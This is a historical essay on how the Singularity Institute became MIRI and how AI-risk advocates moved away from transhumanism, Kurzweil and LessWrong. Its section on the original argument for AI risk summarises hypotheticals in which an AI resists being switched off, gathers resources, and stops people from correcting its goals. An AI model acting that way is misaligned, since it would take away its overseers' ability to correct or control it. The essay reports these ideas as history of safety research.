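# How AI-risk advocates distanced themselves from the Singularity Institute, LessWrong and transhumanism

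## What were the Singularity Institute, LessWrong and the transhumanist movement?

The argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity took its modern form between about 2000 and 2012, among a small circle of people who mostly worked outside universities. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, was at the center of this circle. Many of the institute's supporters met on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Several of the institute's early figures came from transhumanism, a movement that favors using technology to enhance human bodies, minds and lifespans beyond present limits.

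In about 2012, advocates who wanted academics to take AI risk seriously began to reduce their visible links to this circle. They changed names, vocabulary, spokespeople, venues and citations, and sometimes the premises of their argument. How much they gave up depends on how much the argument relied on its origins in this circle.

Six people recur:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI and reasoning, co-founded the Singularity Institute and founded LessWrong.
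- Luke Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director from that November until 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.
- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*.
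- Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and later the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, has been one of the institute's donors since 2010.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig.

### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

Modern transhumanism grew up around a magazine and a mailing list. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, using "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The institute held conferences, but Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, wrote that its email list was perhaps more important, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. The movement's interests included life extension, molecular nanotechnology, "uploading"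 (transferring a human mind to a computer) and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them). Two early cryonics organizations had gone bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and outsiders had already come to see the practice as a macabre scam.

The Extropians also had political views. *The Extropian Principles* (More 1996) defined extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase extropy, a measure that included intelligence, energy, opportunity and growth. Its principle of "spontaneous order" gave the movement a libertarian flavor. When a Dutch subscriber asked in 1997 how extropianism differed from transhumanism, Bostrom replied on the list that extropians added a political doctrine, roughly that something like anarcho-capitalism is a good thing. He considered every extropian a transhumanist, but not the other way round.

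In early 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted it to be open to all political views and to make transhumanism more mature and academically respectable, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. So transhumanists were the first to act on the worry about looking like a cult, before the Singularity Institute existed.

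Yudkowsky became involved in the transhumanist movement as a teenager. Born in 1979, he grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago and left school after eighth grade because of chronic ill health, according to a profile in DT Next. He discovered transhumanism through a popular book by Ed Regis and the idea of the singularity through the novelist Vernor Vinge, according to the New Statesman (2025). By September 1998 he was debating Vinge himself on the Extropians list, in an exchange about whether humans could understand posthuman minds at all (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in that exchange, became both an influence on Yudkowsky and one of his main critics.

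In March 1999 Yudkowsky launched his own mailing list for people who wanted to act. Its announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), stated the aim of bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Members were to discuss specific efforts and immediate choices, and leave futuristic debate to other lists. On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, which began in the Atlanta area and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005.

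### From building a superhuman AI to warning about one

The institute did not begin as a safety organization in the present sense. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a long strategy document published seven months before the founding, proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself, then use its added intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He saw AI as the way to get ahead of it, which made speed a safety measure. His announcement of the plan to the Extropians, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), gave 2010 as the target date.

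The plan also had a section on publicity that resembles later debates. Yudkowsky listed audiences to win over or at least not alarm, including programmers, chief executives, politicians and religious fundamentalists. He asked whether Singularitarians should tone the message down. He answered that maybe they should in introductory pages and print, but he saw no point in doing so on the advanced websites, because opponents would accuse Singularitarians of plotting the end of humanity whatever they admitted to.

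On its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, the Singularity Institute gave its mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was its term for a superhuman AI with goals that are good for humanity. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky sent out a notice, carried in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. In it he described the institute's long-term purpose as designing and teaching the AI that "becomes the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence".

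In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002. He had believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the result would be too smart to go wrong. Even after he took up Friendly AI as a problem, he did not feel that failure was possible. Then he worked out what his 1997 AI proposals would have done, so far as they were coherent, and concluded that they would have killed everyone. He decided to build nothing until he positively knew it was safe. Yudkowsky gave this account years later and had the most at stake in it, but the public record broadly fits, in that the early papers were designs and the warnings grew stronger afterwards. In *The SIAI Voice* (2004), for instance, the Singularity Institute asked for volunteers for "3 Laws Unsafe", a website it was preparing to coincide with a summer film release. The title referred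 to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

The turn was gradual and never complete. In 2007 the institute made Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build general AI, its director of research, and in 2008 it supported the founding of OpenCog, his open-source project to build it. Its 2010 mission statement put theory first and added building a research community. In 2013 the mission still included implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary".

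In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who solved Friendliness first would not be the first to build one. He also doubted that anyone could solve it without a concrete AI design to work on. Another commenter wrote, more rudely, that AI researchers ignored Yudkowsky because his method was "misguided to the point of silliness" and too vague to use, not because they were dim or because academia could not accept radical ideas. If that was the typical researcher's complaint, a new name would not address it.

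### Two meanings of "singularity"

The word in the institute's name caused trouble from the start, because it had at least two meanings that lead to different predictions.

The popular meaning of "the Singularity" comes from Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil plots measures of technology over time, such as the number of transistors on a chip (Moore's law), internet speed and the resolution of brain scans. He finds that they grow exponentially and projects them forward to arrive at a date of 2045 for the Singularity, according to LessWrong's reference page on the subject. In this sense, the Singularity is the far end of a trend already under way, in which humans and machines merge.

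The institute's founders had a different idea in mind, which goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This argument does not depend on smooth curves or on a date.

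Yudkowsky (2007) wrote, by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, that an intelligence explosion requires each improvement in intelligence to set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *k*, a single improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements. The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the sum has no ceiling, and the process continues until it reaches a physical limit. Much of the dispute over the intelligence explosion is about whether *k* would exceed 1, and for how long.

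Taken strictly, the two ideas conflict. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like assumes that progress keeps its old pace, which an intelligence explosion would break. Yudkowsky described another school, which he credited to Vinge and called the original one. It holds that the future beyond smarter-than-human minds is unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as such a mind to know what it will do. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) had expected the "imminent creation" of greater-than-human intelligence, by any of several means. Yudkowsky complained that people mixed the schools together into "Singularity paste", or heard only that some nerds had a religion.

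In a March 2000 letter to a programmers' magazine, Yudkowsky had already objected to using "singularity" to mean rapid change. He later reposted the letter in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001). His objection had little effect. When a science journalist interviewed him in 2008, the conversation went badly because the journalist took him for a follower of Kurzweil, as the journalist admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

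### Summits, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality

The institute caused some of the confusion itself. From 2006 to 2012 its best-known activity was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that it founded with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first took place at Stanford. When *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the blog Fight Aging!, described the institute as the driving force, the institute's director, Tyler Emerson, wrote in to say that the Summit was formally a Stanford event, run by the university's Symbolic Systems Program. He said the co-sponsors included the institute and the Stanford Transhumanist Association.

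The conference grew to cover futurism in general. In 2009, more than 800 people came to New York to hear Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers, the anti-aging campaigner Aubrey de Grey and others. A weekend ticket cost $498. Forbes (2009) described the Singularity as the point at which machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses" human intelligence, which is much closer to Kurzweil's idea than to Good's. Skeptics and academics also spoke, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists Bostrom and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter among the past speakers. But a researcher who knew the institute only through its conference would have had good reason to associate it with Kurzweil.

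LessWrong drew a different crowd. Hanson launched a blog called *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and he and Yudkowsky were its main writers until 2009. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored it, according to the entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky* in Kris Yotam's wiki. Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences there, a very long series of essays on evidence, belief, bias and AI. He founded LessWrong in February 2009 as a community site for the same subjects, and the social circle that grew up around it came to call itself the rationalist community.

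The forum also brought in staff and money. Many participants in the institute's visiting fellows program had first come across it on LessWrong. Yudkowsky began publishing his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in 2010, and according to Timelines Wiki, at least four major donors in 2013 named it as an early point of contact. Neither the forum nor the fan fiction was likely to impress a computer science professor, but the donations they attracted paid for the institute's research.

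In 2012 the institute began transferring some of its activities to other organizations. Its training in reasoning moved to the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organization whose establishment the institute announced that May. In December it sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organization that Kurzweil had co-founded. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that for 12 years the institute had "largely focused on movement-building", through the Summit, LessWrong and other programs, and that this work was now done well enough. In Singularity University's announcement of the sale, he said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that the institute would change its name and wanted to hire mathematicians.

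When institute staff visited IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, on 14 December, the notice of their talk still described the institute as a networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors, and mentioned the Summit's 1,000 attendees and its coverage in *TIME* and *Forbes*. Research groups introducing themselves to AI researchers more usually mention their results.

### The original argument for AI risk

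By then the institute did have papers to show. In a 2011 abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Anna Salamon of the institute and Bostrom wrote that human-level AI might arrive this century and that systems far beyond all of humanity might follow fairly rapidly. Muehlhauser and Salamon published a full chapter under the same title in 2012. They defended three claims: there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100; vastly superhuman AI would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion; and an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits.

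The reasoning behind the last two claims has four steps.

1. Intelligence explosion. An AI able to improve AI would quickly become far more capable than humans. Muehlhauser and Salamon pointed to advantages that a digital mind has over a brain: it can run on more hardware, make copies of itself and edit its own workings. Hanson disputed this step in a long debate with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. He expected improvements to come from many projects that trade and copy from one another, so that no single AI would leap ahead of the rest of the world.

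2. Orthogonality thesis. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom gave the thesis its name in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, but it is also the lesson that Yudkowsky says he learned between 2000 and 2003, when he stopped expecting a superintelligence to arrive at human morality by itself. The thesis concerns what is possible. It rules out the comforting thought that a smart enough machine must be good, and it leaves open how likely a bad one is.

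3. Convergent instrumental goals. Some subgoals help with almost any final goal, so a capable AI can be expected to adopt them whatever it was built for. Staying in operation is one, since an AI that someone has switched off achieves nothing, and gaining resources is another. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro spoke about the nature of self-improving AI at the 2007 Summit, as the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* records. In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, he argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire more resources unless its designers took special care.

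4. Difficulty of specifying human values. The obvious remedy is to give the AI good goals, and this is harder than it looks. People's values are many and partly unspoken, and a powerful optimizer pursues what its goal literally says. Tell it to maximize human pleasure and it might wire people's brains to produce pleasure and nothing else. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", tried to go around the problem by having the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He did not claim to know how to program that.

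Together, the steps imply that the first AI to undergo an intelligence explosion would have the power to do as it liked, goals that nobody had managed to get right, and reasons to stop people from correcting it. The speed of the first step matters a great deal, because if AI improved slowly, developers could find and fix a bad goal while the system was still too weak to resist. If it improved within days or weeks, they would have to solve the fourth problem in advance and get it right the first time. This is why the institute wanted mathematicians to work on Friendly AI decades before anyone could build it.

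None of the four steps involves life extension, cryonics, libertarian politics or Kurzweil's curves, so an advocate could drop transhumanism altogether and keep the argument. But an advocate who dropped the intelligence explosion would need a different reason for urgency.

### Rationalists, transhumanists and effective altruists

Transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists share members and money but have different aims, though outsiders often treat them as one group. Transhumanists want to enhance the human condition through technology. Rationalists want to reason better, and many concluded, as Yudkowsky did, that AI is the most important thing to reason about. Effective altruists want to use evidence and argument to do the most good they can, and most of their early work concerned global poverty.

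The rationalists are descended from the transhumanists. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More says that Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the Extropian movement. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, describes the rationalists as descended from the Extropians. He considers effective altruism a largely separate philosophical movement that appeals to some rationalists and took up AI safety after the basic ideas were in place.

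That is right about the order of events, but "largely separate" understates the later ties. Karnofsky is the clearest case. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that the LessWrong community's values overlapped strongly with GiveWell's, that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. He still did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments, he wrote that it bothered him that arguments for working on such risks sounded as though they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people carrying it out. He attended that year's Summit anyway. Open Philanthropy, which he later co-founded, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum.

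## Why did the Singularity Institute become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute?

The Singularity Institute changed its name on 30 January 2013 and gave two reasons. It had promised Singularity University that it would do so when it sold the university the Singularity Summit, and researchers had said they could feel awkward working under a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". But Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, had started asking for new names in June 2012, more than five months before the sale. He thought the word "Singularity" might be keeping away people the institute wanted to reach.

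### Complaints about the old name

On 19 June 2012, Muehlhauser posted *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”* on LessWrong. He began with the story of a potential supporter who had found the institute's old website and wondered whether its mission was worth caring about. The supporter sent the institute's short summary of its views to an AI researcher for an opinion. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and sent back a critique of Ray Kurzweil's technology curves, apparently without reading the summary, which contained nothing about accelerating change.

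A friend in Britain had told Muehlhauser that he never used the word "singularity" when talking about AI risk, because people he knew thought Kurzweil's kind of singularity was "a bit mental". Muehlhauser thought most people now knew the word only in Kurzweil's sense. He expected LessWrong's readers to be fond of it, and he knew that technical writers still often used it to mean an intelligence explosion, but he didn't think either was a strong reason to keep it.

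Several commenters raised similar concerns. One had watched "a prestigious academic type" dismiss the institute out of hand because of its name. Another could imagine a famous researcher or donor supporting the institute's work but not wanting to be linked with the singularity. A third thought that explaining the difference could make matters worse, because someone who already saw singularity believers as cranks obsessed with curves would take it for a doctrinal squabble among them.

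Elsewhere on LessWrong, a supporter with experience of academics wrote that those who heard of Kurzweil, Singularity University, the Summit and the Singularity Institute assumed that the institute was behind all the rest. These academics, the supporter said, found Kurzweil's ideas about exponential change naive and distrusted Singularity University, which charged $25,000 for two months. The supporter wanted the institute to separate its work on decision theory from all singularity ideas, and thought even the intelligence explosion was not essential to that work.

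All these reports came from the institute's own side, and nobody asked the AI researcher in Muehlhauser's story what he or she had read. Still, in all the reports the name did harm because people took the institute for a branch of Kurzweil's movement and rejected claims it did not make. A new name can prevent that mistake, but it does much less about people who read the institute's actual claims and reject them. We can't tell from the reports how many of the academics would have done that.

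### Arguments for keeping it

One commenter in the naming thread objected that the institute was considering an expensive and risky move on the basis of "mere anecdote", and suggested that the AI researcher in the opening story may have read the summary, or at least skimmed it. Its first paragraph described AI that would "snowball" beyond some threshold in a cascade of self-improvements, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for accelerating change. Muehlhauser could not rule this out, since he had only inferred that the researcher had not read the text. If the commenter was right, the institute needed a better summary that began with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI and introduced the intelligence explosion later. It could also add a line under its name, such as "Pioneering safe-AI research".

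One commenter argued that the old name also brought people in. Anyone looking for the accelerating-change singularity would come across the institute, and some of them were smart, comfortable with weird ideas and used to thinking about the far future. The commenter believed that Louie Helm, one of the institute's senior staff, had found it that way.

Muehlhauser gave a partial answer the next year, in the comments on a supporter's essay, *The Singularity Wars* (2013). He said the institute's writing about AI had brought in Helm and many other useful people, but too few who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways". This, he said, was why Yudkowsky had turned to building a community around good reasoning.

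Part of the disagreement was about whom the institute needed. By late 2011, it was planning to find research candidates through professors. A student who volunteers for an odd-sounding group has little to lose, but a professor who sends a doctoral student there is putting their own reputation behind it.

Another commenter doubted that the name mattered much, arguing that if the prestigious academic had looked further, they would have found many premises more far-fetched than the singularity. The commenter thought a more attractive name might only waste that person's time. The most hostile participant called a bland new name "nothing short of lying".

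Muehlhauser had offered four quick suggestions: A.I. Impacts Research, Beneficial Architectures Research, the I. J. Good Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Many readers liked "Center for AI Safety". Others found "safety" juvenile, or asked who would want to join people worried about the safety of something that didn't yet exist. Hardly anyone outside LessWrong had heard of I. J. Good, and "Beneficial Architectures" suggested earthquake-proof buildings. Several readers objected to putting "Friendly" in the name because outsiders might think the institute made androids to befriend people.

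One proposal came close to what the institute eventually did. It argued that names about safety or friendliness call up Hollywood, and recommended a name that suggested advanced technical research and a certain prestige, like that of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

### The sale of the Summit

The institute was already splitting up its work. In 2011 a reader of its *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* asked why it would spin off its rationality training but not the Summit. The institute then asked LessWrong to help name the training body, in *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, admitting that it could not think of a name good enough to test. A reader suggested "Center for Applied Rationality".

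The Summit was harder to give up. Someone in the naming thread suggested that the Singularity Institute keep running the conference and that a new organization take over the AI-risk work. Another reader replied that the Summit supplied a lot of the institute's revenue. In July 2012 the institute still planned to hold that year's Summit itself, according to *SI’s Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012).

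On 6 December Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the "Singularity Institute" brand and the domain singularity.org, which the institute had only recently acquired. The institute would carry on under a name it had yet to choose, and would help produce the Summit in some later years. The university meant to expand the program to cover the subjects it taught, including energy, biotechnology and entrepreneurship, which would take the conference further from AI risk.

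The Singularity Institute told its supporters that the name change was part of the agreement and was meant to reduce "brand confusion". The institute gave up its name and a yearly source of income in exchange for money to pay researchers. It said it would put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than spend them on daily operations.

People confused the institute with Singularity University. Kurzweil was the driving force behind the university and had also been listed as a member of the institute's board. Based on the minutes, Muehlhauser thought Kurzweil was unaware for most of that time that he was on the board. According to *The Singularity Wars*, graduates of the university would say they had been "at Singularity" last week. Representatives of the institute said journalists almost always mixed up the two organizations. After one representative explained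 to a correspondent that the university had bought the Summit, the correspondent wrote back to offer the institute a product, "now that you have acquired the Singularity Summit".

The essay welcomes the trade, having expected the two organizations to fight over the word. It credits the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain cheaply will pass a disputed resource to whoever values it most. It also argues that the university had the better claim to "Singularity" by then, since the word had come to mean exciting technology in general.

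### The new name and how supporters received it

MIRI said it announced its new name after much discussion and market research. It expected some supporters to complain that "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" did not describe the organization's work, and answered that its market research had shown this to be "a feature, not a bug". Researchers had said that the name should be very general because an organization's activities change over time, and that they could feel awkward working under a name that sounded too narrow or "partisan". A name like "Center for Friendly AI" would have had that effect, because it commits everyone on the staff to one account of the problem and its solution.

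In its announcement, MIRI listed examples of the kind of name it had in mind: the Center for Intelligent Systems at Berkeley, the Stanford AI Laboratory, the Santa Fe Institute, the Institute for Advanced Study, and MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. All five are university departments or well-established research institutes. MIRI did not say how many researchers it had asked or which other names it had tested, so its market research is hard to evaluate, but it does show that the institute wanted researchers' opinions.

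MIRI said its mission "remains the same," namely to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. That was fair as a comparison with 2012, but not with the tax forms of 2000 to 2006, which described the mission as creating such an intelligence.

Supporters mostly approved of the new name. One LessWrong reader had always found "Singularity" pseudoscientific. Another said the new name sounded technical rather than futuristic, though the people and their work were the same. A third looked up "Miri" and found a *Star Trek* episode in which a catastrophe has killed almost everyone except some children. The children think they are immune and refuse to help until the crew convinces them that they will die too. Someone from MIRI replied that nobody there had known the plot.

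*The Singularity Wars* describes a second advantage of the new name. "Artificial intelligence" had been a taboo phrase in the software industry since the field's collapse in the early 1990s, even at a company where the writer had worked, whose founders had studied computer science and AI. By choosing "machine intelligence", the institute had dropped two embarrassing terms at once. *The Singularity Wars* also calls the name perhaps too broad, because it would suit any AI research group, including one rushing to build the thing MIRI worried about.

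### A condition of the sale, or a bid for credibility?

Singularity University's press release, the December newsletter and the January announcement all say that the sale required the institute to change its name. The buyer had paid for the "Singularity Institute" brand, so the institute could not keep it after December.

The dates show that this is only part of the explanation. When Muehlhauser asked for new names in June 2012, his only stated reason was that the word "Singularity" was putting off people the institute wanted to reach. He did not mention Singularity University. In the same post he wrote that the institute "almost certainly" would not change its name within the next year, which would be odd if he was preparing for a sale already under discussion. He also said that the idea had not originally been his, so it must have come up before the post.

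That prediction also counts against the opposite explanation. The institute changed its name after seven months because it had signed a contract. Without the contract, it would probably have spent another year or more testing names.

The contract also did not determine the new name. Any name without "Singularity" would have ended the confusion with Singularity University, including the I. J. Good Institute or some version of "Friendly AI". The institute asked researchers which names they would accept working under and modeled its choice on the names of university laboratories. Most likely, its leaders already wanted a more respectable name, and the sale gave them a deadline and a public reason for the change. That reason, "brand confusion", was true and offended nobody. The January announcement did not mention Kurzweil's curves or the academics who had dismissed the institute. Its remark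 about "partisan" names came closest to the complaints of the previous June.

### What changed besides the name

By early 2013 the institute's former work was divided among three organizations. The Center for Applied Rationality ran the training, Singularity University owned the Summit, and MIRI kept the research. Some supporters had wanted this for years. One commenter on *The Singularity Wars* called it bizarre that the institute had given stage time to speakers who did not really agree with it, and reported being more likely to donate now. The winter fundraiser, which opened on the day the Summit was sold and ran until 20 January, met its goal of $115,000, and matching gifts doubled that. By then donors knew that the institute would change its name, but not what the new name would be.

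MIRI also changed how it communicated with the public. Michael Anissimov, its media director, left in January 2013. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) attributed his departure to the sale of the Summit and "some major changes" in communications strategy, and thanked him warmly. Only weeks earlier, the institute had been promoting his side of transhumanist debates with two well-known skeptics. The biologist P. Z. Myers had written that copying a brain into a computer could not work, and Anissimov replied that Myers had ruled out only one way of scanning it. The writer Kevin Kelly had argued that research cannot speed up without limit, because some of what it studies, such as cell metabolism, takes a fixed amount of time. Anissimov thought faster and smarter minds could get around this by breaking problems into parts and running many experiments in parallel.

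The institute's vocabulary was changing too. In November 2012 Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent a week in Berkeley working on a mathematical problem. In December the Singularity Institute called this a "Friendly AI math workshop". In March 2013 MIRI described it as "what we now call" the 1st MIRI Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection.

The second title describes the mathematics better. The four had worked on paradoxes of self-reference, such as the sentence that asserts its own falsehood. These paradoxes mean that a formal system cannot simply contain a full definition of truth for its own sentences, which makes it harder to prove things about an AI that reasons about itself. They found that carefully using probabilities instead of a plain "true" or "false" gets around many of the paradoxes. A logician could be interested in that result without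 having an opinion about superhuman AI, and the new title no longer implied that one was needed.

In its first months, MIRI separated itself from Kurzweil and the conference, but hardly at all from the rationalist community. The same March newsletter advertised a guide to decision theory that Muehlhauser had written for LessWrong. It also recommended, with a sales pitch by Yudkowsky, a new medical company run by Michael Vassar, the institute's former president.

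The institute had a practical motive for this narrowing as well as a reputational one. In July 2012, Muehlhauser had explained in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that a serious research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of exceptional mathematicians who cared about AI risk. The Summit, LessWrong and Yudkowsky's fan fiction were ways to find both. By December he thought the institute had done enough of that work, which gave it a reason to concentrate on research regardless of what academics thought of its name.

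### What a new name could not answer

The "Holden" of that title was Holden Karnofsky, who had published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong in May 2012, about five weeks before the naming thread. His case is useful for judging how much the name mattered, because the name had not deterred him. He had taken AI risk seriously since at least 2010, read a very large part of what the institute had published and talked at length with its supporters, but he still advised people not to give it money.

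He had three objections to its argument, which Muehlhauser quoted in his reply:

- Karnofsky thought that a superhuman AI built to maximize a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous, however carefully its designers had worked. They would be staking everything on a complicated theory that they could not test first, and he put the chance of a bad outcome above 90%.
- He thought that the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to take it. An advanced AI could work in the same way, presenting plans without carrying them out, and could even help people solve the problem of Friendly AI.
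- The institute's scenario depended on many specific things all turning out as it expected, which made it unlikely.

Muehlhauser accepted that Friendly AI was very hard, but argued that not trying was worse. On tools, meaning AIs that only give advice, he relied on Yudkowsky's reply that they can still go wrong in hidden ways, so their designers need the same expertise as the designers of agents. Muehlhauser added that people would have strong incentives to build agents, because agents are more powerful, and that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might not be.

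These disagreements were about AI and would have been the same under any name, but Muehlhauser brought up the institute's name in his answer to the third objection. Many people believed that the institute's mission depended on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in a very short time. He admitted that this was understandable: "After all, we call ourselves the 'Singularity Institute'". Yudkowsky had also spent a lot of time arguing for a hard takeoff, and the institute's research summary at the time presented the risk in terms of self-improving AI.

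Muehlhauser then made a case for AI safety research that did not depend on a singularity. He argued that machines will eventually perform most tasks, because people can copy and modify them so easily, but that they will not necessarily do what people want. In his view, research can improve the odds that they will, and it should start now because the mathematical problems may take a long time to solve and the incentives favor building AI over making it safe.

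In the last step, he returned to speed, adding that the change might be surprisingly rapid even without an intelligence explosion. If computers powerful enough for human-level AI exist well before the software does, people could run 10 billion copies of the first working program as soon as they can copy it. He called this a "computing overhang". So the old name misrepresented part of the institute's case, but the institute had argued for the more dramatic version for years, and outsiders had not picked it up from the name alone.

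Karnofsky's six other complaints were about the organization. A LessWrong reader reposted them separately, as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, so that they would get their own discussion. Muehlhauser conceded much of the criticism.

| Karnofsky's complaint | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|
| The institute had never clearly answered his three objections | Its arguments were often vague, and it was working on clearer ones |
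| It had few impressive endorsements | Generally true; it had not tried very hard to get them |
| It avoided tests of its own ability, such as commercially useful inventions | Such projects would distract from the mission, and forecasts 30 years ahead give little feedback |
| It believed without good evidence that its people were unusually rational | They probably were more rational than most, but had often overestimated it, himself included |
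| Its activities had little to do with its goals | Movement-building had to come first, to find money and mathematicians |
| It lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget | Two former employees took it; the institute had won court judgments against both and now had better controls |

None of the six criticisms is about the name. Selling the Summit and the departure of the rationality training did more to address them than the renaming, because the organization's remaining activities matched its goals. These changes also bore on the endorsements. Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to Kurzweil and Peter Thiel as impressive backers, but he gathered from their talks at Summits that neither agreed with the institute's specific views. He suspected that they might be supporting it because of the conference.

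Some LessWrong readers were just as critical. One wrote under the repost that, given the missing money and the publication record, it was hard to see why the institute would look worth investing in. In the naming thread, a commenter advised the institute to worry less about what its name signaled and more about what its people did. The institute was warning that nobody should build general AI without a proof that it would be friendly, but the commenter said that two of its listed advisers, Ben Goertzel and Stephen Omohundro, were each trying to build general AI.

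A reader stated the academic objection most bluntly in late 2011, asking Muehlhauser what he would do about the institute's "perceived and actual lack of rigor". The reader wrote that essentially no academics believed the institute was producing high-quality research, and that this suggested it probably wasn't. Yudkowsky had recently said that most of what one needs to know to build Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of general AI. If so, the reader argued, researchers in AI and machine learning should be able to recognize good work by the institute, and they did not. This was one person's report of academic opinion, and a sympathizer could answer that academics had not looked at the work, though that answer holds only if the work would have impressed them.

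The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford worked on much the same risks and also had a name that invited jokes. Muehlhauser acknowledged in his reply that, unlike his own organization, it had a university's credibility and many peer-reviewed publications. He described the Singularity Institute's research as "weird" to the mainstream and admitted that the institute had built up "some bad reputation" that a new organization would not have. The comparison is inexact, because Oxford's institute did not have to contend with a near-namesake run by Kurzweil, but it suggests that an odd name is less of a handicap for people with a university post and a list of journal articles.

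Timelines Wiki credits Muehlhauser with turning the organization around between 2011 and 2015, and dates the new name, the shift to research and better relations with AI researchers to that period. Because these changes overlapped, the timeline doesn't show how much the name contributed to the turnaround. The new name could lead researchers who would have stopped reading at "Singularity" to consider MIRI's work, but they would then judge it by its mathematics. In March 2013 MIRI had not yet written up the results of its November workshop and was preparing a second one for April.

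## What did advocates tell each other about addressing AI researchers?

After the name change, MIRI's staff and friends still disagreed about what it should tell researchers once it had their attention. On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky and two young scientists from Stanford. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. Muehlhauser and Steinhardt talked again, alone, on 21 January 2014.

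MIRI published both conversations itself, in paraphrased form. It edited the October transcript partly to keep some content private, and released a summary only once all five people were happy with it. The speakers may have said more calculating things that were edited out, but the published versions are fairly frank.

### Mathematicians or AI researchers?

Karnofsky had called the October meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. One of his main questions was whether MIRI was courting the right people.

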